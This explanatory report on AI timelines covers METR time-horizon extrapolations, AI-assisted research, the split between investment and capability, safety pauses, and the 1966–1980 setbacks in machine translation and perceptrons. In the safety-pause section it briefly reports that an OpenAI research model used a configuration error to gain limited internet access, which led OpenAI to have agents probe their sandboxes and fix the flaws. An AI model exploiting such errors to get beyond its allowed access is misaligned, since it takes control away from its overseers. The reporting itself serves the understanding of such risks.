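If the trend continues, AI would complete half of month-long software tasks by about April 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by about February 2028 if it doubles every seven. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. A tenfold increase requires about 3.3 doublings, which would take about 13 months at the faster rate and about 23 months at the slower one, counting from March 2026.

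The November result gives almost the same date. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, two more doublings at 3.6 months each would take until April 2027.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Mythos Preview's true horizon was close to 16 hours, although METR gives this only as a minimum.
- The doubling time stays constant, which probably requires spending on computing and research to keep growing.
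- Month-long tasks are harder than day-long ones in the same way that day-long ones are harder than hour-long ones. A month-long project may require new skills, such as noticing in the third week that the original plan was wrong.
- METR's tasks are representative of the work that the forecaster cares about.
- Succeeding half the time is good enough.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) applies the same method to a working week, month and year, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. It describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation and not a forecast of when AI will replace products, which is the right way to treat these dates too.

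Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about three hours, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether such gaps arise because an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, so the measured drop is somewhat larger than this would predict.

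The reply is that a stricter standard delays the date but doesn't stop the trend. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, every horizon doubles at the same rate. Drawing METR's type of curve through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at three hours gives these rough figures:

| Success required | Horizon in spring 2026 | Months to 160 hours, doubling every 4 months | Months to 160 hours, doubling every 7 months |
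|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 13 | 23 |
| 80% | 3 hours | 23 | 40 |
| 95% | About half an hour | 34 | 59 |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | 45 | 79 |

The last two rows extend the curve well beyond the two points that fix it, so they show only the rough size of the effect. At 99% reliability, month-long tasks would arrive in about 2030 at the faster rate and in late 2032 at the slower one. Many jobs don't require 99% reliability from people, who also fail at month-long projects, and a failure does little harm when an easy test can catch it. The later dates matter for work in which a hidden mistake can do serious harm.

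### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, whose timelines are among the shortest, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". To forecast when an automated coder will arrive, the project's researchers need the current horizon, the horizon an automated coder would require, and how fast the horizon will grow from one to the other. The required horizon is a judgement, and in April Kokotajlo put it at about a year at 80% success.

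Going from three hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.4 doublings. At a constant four months each, they would take about 37 months and end in spring 2029, later than his date of mid-2028. His date fits if the doublings get faster. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before, they would take about 27 months in total. This reconstruction uses round numbers and leaves out most of the group's model. The main reason to expect faster doublings is that AI can help with AI research.

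In August, the group added two methods that extend trends in revenue and in how much AI speeds up engineers to the levels that an automated coder would imply. Revenue indicates how much useful work AI does. The agreement between the three methods protects the forecast against a flaw in METR's tasks, but much less against a general slowdown, which all three would miss.

### AI that speeds up AI research

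If AI makes research faster, better AI arrives sooner and makes research faster still. This is called recursive self-improvement. The best evidence about it so far comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026.

METR found that Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall estimate was a doubling, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the comparison included three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, was 1.7.

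METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of it, then on the simplest reading Anthropic without that assistance would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. But the 80% figure is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster by comparison. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

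Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, with some saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

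A doubling of speed does not by itself make AI progress self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loops with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. For example, if a 10% improvement in AI makes research 5% faster, and that in turn makes AI another 4% better, the elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The next round adds 1.6%, the one after that 0.64%, and the total improvement levels off at about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

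Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening. The calculation was published in September, before METR's report on Anthropic, and a forecaster should probably put somewhat more weight on strong loops now. The report doesn't overturn the earlier conclusion, because a loop with a product below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. The month-long-task estimate above doesn't need a self-sustaining loop, but Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date needs a stronger effect because it requires the doublings to keep getting shorter.

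A doubling time of 3.6 months, measured in late 2026, already includes whatever help AI was giving researchers. A forecaster who halves that figure because Anthropic is moving twice as fast would be counting the same acceleration twice.

### Tests and real work

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become very good at the tests that AI companies optimise for without improving as much at other valuable work. This is probably the most serious problem with using time horizons to forecast human-level AI.

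Real work often differs from METR's original tasks, which were well defined, self-contained and scorable by a program. Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. When METR added tasks requiring judgement to its November tests, the models did badly. They produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful when asked to design new tests of AI systems, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch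 expects of an employee.

Even a task with a clear score can be hard if the easy improvements are gone. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models, all from before GPT-6 Astra, up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, while human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1%.

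Naam makes the same objection with data from inside AI companies. In September he thought OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks were flat. By November, with more data, he estimated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

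Part of this gap comes from how people measure task time. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and someone who knows the code well can be up to ten times as fast. If the company figures reflect the speed of such insiders, the gap could shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3.3, or less than two doublings. A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by seven months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, because a growing gap would keep lengthening the delay.

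Results on OpenAI's longer tasks suggest faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about 23% of the time at least roughly doubled in seven months. This fits the slower of METR's trends and may fit a faster one.

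Both findings can be true if agents are improving at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. In OpenAI's data, agents' success rates range from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The company warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid the tasks that agents get wrong.

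For AI research, this evidence supports forecasting continued rapid progress, but from a lower starting point than the test results suggest. It is much weaker evidence about work where nobody can quickly check the answer. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come mostly from people.

### Why earlier AI failed, on this view

People who start from current progress have to explain why the earlier booms came nowhere near human-level AI. They usually say that computers were far too weak. A large computer of the mid-1970s carried out around a million instructions a second, while a single AI chip today performs around a million billion simple calculations a second. If ability depends on computing power roughly as scaling laws suggest, researchers in the 1970s had no chance of reaching human-level AI, however good their ideas were. Their failure would be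 weak evidence about systems with a billion times as much computing power.

This argument works well for the neural networks of the 1980s, because developers still train networks with a refined version of the same method and get far better results with far more computing and data. It works less well for expert systems, because faster computers apply rules more quickly but people still have to write them. Defenders can answer that researchers wrote rules by hand partly because their machines were too weak to learn from data. That may be so, but many researchers also believed that hand-written rules were the right approach, and forecasters can't rule out that today's researchers are wrong about their own approach in a different way.

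This explanation can be tested. If computing for AI keeps growing quickly and abilities stop improving, weak computers were not the whole problem. Even the seven-month doubling time implies a 50% horizon of 160 hours by about February 2028. If the best systems were still far short of that on a fresh set of tasks after two more years of fast growth in computing, the case for extending the trend would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if horizons on checkable tasks kept rising while results on work that needs judgement did not improve. A slowdown after a large cut in spending would be harder to interpret, because people who trust the trend expect progress to slow when its inputs do.

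## The case for forecasting investment and capability separately

The question "Will there be another AI winter?" combines two questions, whether funding will collapse and whether capabilities will stall. Forecasters can give each event its own probability and then ask how much one would affect the other. They can think a funding collapse by 2030 is fairly likely and still expect AI to keep gaining abilities.

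Money and capability can combine in four ways.

| Spending on AI | AI's abilities | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Holds up | Improve | Deep learning since 2012 |
| Holds up | Stall | Hypothetical: companies keep paying for AI that people find useful, but new abilities stop coming |
| Collapses | Improve | Neural networks in the 1990s, which researchers kept improving after much of the money had left AI |
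| Collapses | Stall | Expert systems after 1987, when companies stopped buying them and the programs gained little |

Expert systems and neural networks are in different rows even though they went through the same collapse. A forecaster who watched only the market for expert systems in 1990 would have missed the approach behind today's AI.

### The dot-com crash

The Nasdaq, a share index full of internet companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. US venture capital investment fell from about $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Yet the number of people online worldwide rose from roughly 400 million in 2000 to a billion in 2005, and the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from a few percent to about a third.

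*What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) describes how the dot-com bubble wasted pension funds' money on doomed startups but left good conditions for new growth. Doctorow contrasts it with cryptocurrency and the financial derivatives behind the 2008 crisis, which left very little that anyone could reuse. An AI bust would leave behind trained models, published methods, data centres and many skilled people. The chips would lose value faster than the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s did, because the computing power that new chips offer per dollar doubles about every two years.

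The dot-com case is weaker evidence about AI timelines than it looks, because it mostly shows people adopting a technology that already worked. Hundreds of millions of people could keep using today's AI models after a crash without anyone getting closer to human-level AI.

### A 2023 forecast against a winter

In March 2023, Grunewald replied in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* to a Twitter thread in which William Eden had predicted one. Eden argued that AI was too unreliable for most valuable work, that the world could supply at most about a hundred times more computing power for it, and that products like ChatGPT cost too much to run.

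Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, thought reliability was a smaller problem than it seemed because people pay most attention to the hardest things AI can do, where it often fails, while it becomes dependable at older tasks. GPT-3 had failed all 50 attempts to sort a list of ten single-digit numbers, but ChatGPT succeeded in all five of his own tests. He also expected chips and algorithms to keep improving and running costs to fall.

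He defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI, and gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2030. According to his footnotes, corporate investment in AI appears to have fallen 49% from 2014 to 2015, just short of his threshold. This is a difficulty for his definition, because 2015 was a very good year for capability. That October, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player in an even game.

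Readers raised the same problem in the comments:

- titotal thought the dot-com crash would meet the definition, although nobody would call 2002 to 2010 an "internet winter". This commenter gave a fall of that size more than a 30% chance, but considered an "AI autumn" more likely, with steady investment, wide use and far fewer advances.
- aogara expected money and data to run short. Spending on training runs had grown tenfold every two years, which would mean $100 billion runs by 2032, three times Google's entire research budget.
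- Matthew Barnett warned that nobody understood the rate of algorithmic progress well. The estimate in the essay, from image recognition, was that the computing needed for a given result halved every 4 to 25 months.
- MaxRa pointed out that investment might also fall after transformative AI arrived, when the world could change in unpredictable ways.

Grunewald replied that he had deliberately chosen a loose definition to show that a winter was unlikely even on terms that favoured Eden. His 5% estimate is therefore a bolder claim, because it covers mild busts as well as severe ones. He and titotal were estimating the probability of the same event, so they disagreed about how often investment collapses, not about what counts as a winter.

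His forecasts have had mixed results so far.

| Forecast in March 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5% chance that annual AI investment halves by 2030 | Open |
| Running a model like GPT-3.5 will cost about as much as a search query in three to six years | Probably came true early |
| ChatGPT and many similar products will be profitable within one to two years | Doubtful |
| More than a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Open |

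Running costs fell much faster than Grunewald expected. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Whether his forecast about profits was right depends on which costs count. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, but much of its spending went on developing new models, and Grunewald was writing about products.

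Investment has grown so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Eden's limit on computing also looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Those rates imply that chipmakers were adding about 70 times as much capacity each quarter in autumn 2026 as at the start of 2023, and the amount was still rising.

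aogara returned to the comments in February 2024, quoted the line "Money can't continue scaling like this", and added "Or can it?" with a link to a report that OpenAI's Sam Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chips.

### Progress that depends on spending

Forecasting money and capability separately is most useful if AI can keep improving after spending stops growing. Recent history can't show whether it would, because spending and capability have risen together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the growth of time horizons depends on the growth of computing. It has two equations:

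Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the computing used for training, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a third of the computing, A triples. The product A × C is effective computing, and F turns it into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the computing power researchers use for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments bring faster progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

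Both sources of progress therefore depend on computing. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, and the past relationship between computing and time horizons continues, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a doubling that took seven months would take fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this approach to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their model, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after spending growth slows.

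They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. Time horizons rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. They didn't consider this decisive, since the test covered only two families and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

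The test supports the first equation, in which more computing gives longer time horizons when algorithms stay the same. But it provides little evidence on the question that matters most here, whether algorithms would stop improving if researchers had no more computing for experiments.

In the model, computing power is the only limit on algorithmic research, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. METR's report on Anthropic gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the recent acceleration. Growth in computing power for experiments may still have contributed.

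### How long computing can keep growing

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the computing used to train AI models could keep growing until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much as the largest did when the report came out, and would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The report lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown.

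Even willing investors have to wait for construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes an AI company to expand at different levels of spending.

| What the company has to do | Spending on computing | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
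| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors don't know what returns to expect, so they are likely to expand in steps and see how each one pays off before funding the next. Every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait. Epoch calculated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

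The slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the leading companies' budgets. Epoch's calculation started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but by November 2026 its estimates were threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, both faster than the growth in chip supply. AI companies can outgrow supply for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of AI computing in 2025, so their share can rise fivefold at most.

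Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months by around 2027 and to make little economic sense beyond that length, because a company would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. One speaker in *AI in 2040*, an Epoch AI discussion of longer-term trends, thought the computing power used for training was probably no longer growing fivefold a year.

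*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that funding growth will end around 2029 unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. If it does end, repeating this decade's growth in computing would take until about 2050.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing. This agrees with the illustrative scaling law above, where each tenfold increase in computing cuts the reducible part of the error by about 11%, so six of them, a millionfold increase, roughly halve it. Ord concludes that each further gain from computing will soon become too expensive.

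In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord predicted a slight slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning about a hundredfold before it reached the scale of the largest training runs. METR's November results don't show even a slight slowdown, but Ord's main prediction is about 2027 and later, and he had allowed that tests might keep improving as companies spent more on running the models.

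### How much a freeze would delay progress

The following illustrative calculation estimates how long AI developers would take to increase effective computing a thousandfold. At the fastest rates in the table, they would take about 32 months, which is the time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Over that period, the time horizon grew from four minutes to about five hours.

If computing and algorithms improve by constant factors each year, the time is log(1,000) divided by the logarithm of the two factors multiplied together.

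| Case | Computing, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective computing, per year | Years to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth continues | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 |
| Computing grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 3.4 |
| Training budgets freeze | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 4.8 |
| Budgets freeze and algorithms improve about half as fast | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.4× | 8 |
| Budgets freeze and algorithms slow in proportion to computing | 1.4× | 1.26× | 1.8× | 12 |

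The amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, which matches Grunewald's figure of a doubling every 2.1 years. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a forum post, combines this growth with a threefold annual gain from algorithms and finds that effective computing would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if investment stopped rising as a share of the economy.

The last row uses the model by Whitfill and colleagues. If budgets are frozen, the logarithmic growth rate of computing falls to about a fifth of its previous level. Algorithmic progress eventually slows by the same proportion, so the same progress takes almost five times as long. The 12-year figure is too long for the period just after a freeze, because algorithmic progress would slow gradually.

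A funding collapse would cut budgets instead of freezing them, but in this calculation a single cut adds only a modest delay. If training budgets halve and then stay level while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the thousandfold gain arrives about six months later than with a freeze. A 90% cut adds about 1.6 years.

A collapse in funding is therefore more likely to delay progress than to halt it. Progress would halt only if chips and algorithms both stopped improving, or if their improvements stopped producing new abilities. Researchers would still know what they knew before the crash, and people would still want better chips for other purposes.

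Several of the calculation's assumptions could fail:

- Algorithmic progress may be much faster or slower than threefold. Barnett's range of 4 to 25 months per halving is equivalent to anything from 8× to 1.4× a year. With frozen budgets, the thousandfold gain could take less than three years or more than ten.
- Chips may improve more slowly after a collapse, because AI sales now pay for much of the research behind them.
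- A company that is short of money may move chips from research to serving paying customers, so its training budget could fall further than its total spending.
- Effective computing may stop producing the abilities that matter. If Marcus is right that language models need world models they can't learn from more training, a thousandfold gain might bring little progress towards human-level AI.
- AI may take over enough of the research to speed up algorithmic progress even when computing hardly grows.

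The first four mostly make long delays more likely, and the last could cancel much of the delay.

### AI as a normal technology

Forecasts should also separate capability from economic effects. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades.

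"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from the slow spread of those products through the economy. Progress can be fast at one stage and slow at the next. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for about forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around many small electric motors instead of one large steam engine.

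Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that a high score on a bar exam is weak evidence of whether AI can do a lawyer's job, since the job doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

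The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for regulators or persuading customers. If AI speeds up research inside these companies, capability could rise quickly while most workplaces change little.

The effect of slow adoption on a forecast depends on what is being predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that can do the work at a limited cost, but it doesn't require employers to have adopted it. A forecast of when AI will replace most office workers would have to allow for decades of reorganisation.

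Investors, however, need customers to pay. If capability rises quickly but adoption doesn't, investors may withdraw while AI is still improving, which would put AI in the third row of the first table. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five big technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would depend more on borrowing or on investors' patience.

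### Pauses for safety

When funders cut support for AI in the past, it was usually because AI had disappointed them. In 2026, AI companies interrupted their own work because they were worried about what their systems could do.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

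OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than seven weeks after it resumed training. OpenAI said the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The pause didn't keep OpenAI from releasing a better model that autumn, but much of the work on it may have come before the pause, so the release doesn't show that pauses have no effect on progress.

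Anthropic's pause is longer. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a more capable model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, while smaller research projects continued. It planned to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

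These pauses hardly change a timeline. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for six weeks would lose about a third of a doubling, and Anthropic didn't stop all of its work.

Longer interruptions are possible because the companies and many of their employees now support slower development. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

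Amodei proposed in his November essay that Congress require companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. If a company produced a new generation every six months and could do nothing useful during the wait, each generation would take eight or nine months, and progress would be 25–33% slower. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

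Past AI booms can't provide a base rate for deliberate pauses in AI development. Pauses also become more likely as AI becomes more capable, so the fastest technical progress could bring the strongest restrictions. Forecasts like the AI Futures Project's now assume no deliberate slowdown. To predict when human-level AI will actually arrive, a forecaster has to add the chance and likely length of one.

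Investment can hold up during a pause. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Because the company still has its chips, money and staff, it can resume much faster than a field that has lost its funding. A long pause by one company would let its competitors catch up, but an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

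## The setbacks of 1966 to 1980 and whether they were a winter

The usual history of AI includes a first winter from about 1974 to 1980, and people who expect another one count it as a precedent. The label covers several separate setbacks. US agencies stopped funding machine translation, neural networks lost most of their support, programs that solved small problems failed on bigger ones, and the British and American governments changed what research they would fund. Some of these setbacks had little to do with how well AI was working, and one historian argues that the field kept growing throughout.

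### Machine translation

The Georgetown–IBM translation program of 1954 had only six rules of grammar but was called a "robot brain" in one headline. Its makers suggested that machines might be translating important kinds of text within three to five years. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted to read Soviet science, and they paid for about a decade of translation research.

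Researchers soon ran into the ambiguity of ordinary words. In 1960 Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, gave the example "The box was in the pen." A reader sees at once that the pen is a child's playpen, because people know roughly how big boxes and fountain pens are. Dictionaries don't contain that sort of knowledge, and Bar-Hillel doubted that anyone could supply all of it to a program. A ten-word sentence in which each word has three meanings has 3^10, or 59,049, possible readings, and a program that tried them all would still have to choose one. Hutchins (2014) writes that researchers met "semantic barriers" and saw no straightforward way past them.

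In April 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Pierce had little patience with forecasts. Muehlhauser recounts that at a 1961 panel, Marvin Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually be able to read, and Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Pierce (1965) reported the committee's main finding that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of it. He counted only translation that needed no human editing. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed editors, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

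Much of ALPAC's final report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concerned the demand for translation. As Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*, the committee found no shortage of translators, since one agency had 4,000 under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. It also said scientists could learn to read Russian papers in 200 hours or less. The US Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days to process a document, mainly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65.

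Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but criticizes some of the committee's arguments. The committee printed recent translations of ordinary scientific text beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable. The comparison was unfair because the 1954 program only had to handle sentences its makers had prepared it for. The committee also said the government had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects. Hutchins thinks translation research received closer to $12–13 million, because much of the rest went to computer equipment.

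US government support for machine translation largely disappeared for about twenty years, though the break was less sudden than people often say. Projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before the committee reported, and Georgetown's received no funding after 1963. Nelson (1967) found a few American projects still running, and the one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, later developed SYSTRAN, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970.

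Funding for this branch of AI did collapse, and the technical disappointment behind the collapse was real. But the committee was judging whether machines could beat human Russian-to-English translators, who were in plentiful supply, and a technology can fail that test while still improving. Pierce himself wanted the National Science Foundation to fund research on computers and language on a reasonably large scale. He argued that small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive", which is close to Dreyfus's complaint about first steps.

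### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron with money from the US Navy. It learned to sort images into two categories. According to The Conversation, the Navy told The New York Times in 1958 that the perceptron would lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

A simple perceptron outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its connection strength, is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The training procedure strengthens the connections from the active inputs if the perceptron wrongly outputs 0, and weakens them if it wrongly outputs 1. Mathematicians proved that if any set of strengths gives the right answers, this procedure will find one.

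For some very simple tasks, no choice of connection strengths and threshold works. The best-known example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the two connection strengths are a and b, and the threshold is t.

| First input | Second input | Correct output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b > t |
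| 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ t |

If a and b are both greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. Because t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t. But the pair (1, 1) requires a + b to be no greater than t. No values of a, b and t satisfy all four requirements, however long the training lasts.

Rosenblatt's machines were a little more capable than this, because they had a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the adjustable connections. A detector that responds only when both inputs are 1 is enough to solve exclusive-or. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert therefore asked how much of an image each detector would have to cover. They proved that at least one detector must cover the whole image for the machine to tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even. To tell whether a shape is all in one piece, the detectors have to cover more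 and more points as the image grows. These requirements remove most of the appeal of a machine that was supposed to combine many small, local observations.

Minsky and Papert did not prove that neural networks in general have these limits. A network with another layer of adjustable connections can compute exclusive-or, though nobody at the time had a good way to train one. They expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but presented this as a guess.

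According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing". The book *Perceptrons* probably wasn't the only reason. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the four AI researchers who won early Turing Awards, computer science's highest honour, all favoured symbolic AI. They included the founders of the three leading American laboratories. Rosenblatt, the perceptron's main advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971.

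The Conversation says that the first winter began in 1974, after the perceived failure of the perceptron. That link seems doubtful, because the book *Perceptrons* had come out five years earlier and the big symbolic laboratories had never depended on perceptrons. Neural networks had their own winter, which began while the rest of AI was still doing well. The sceptics were right about Rosenblatt's machine, but funders who thought the book's proofs applied to every kind of neural network were wrong, although this took decades to become obvious.

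### Combinatorial explosion

Symbolic programs had a different problem. Many of them worked by search, trying a possible step, then every possible step after that, until they reached a solution. The number of possibilities multiplies with each step, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion. A chess position typically allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks d moves ahead, counting both players' moves, has to consider about 35^d positions.

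| Moves ahead | Positions | Time at a million positions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2,800 trillion | 87 years |

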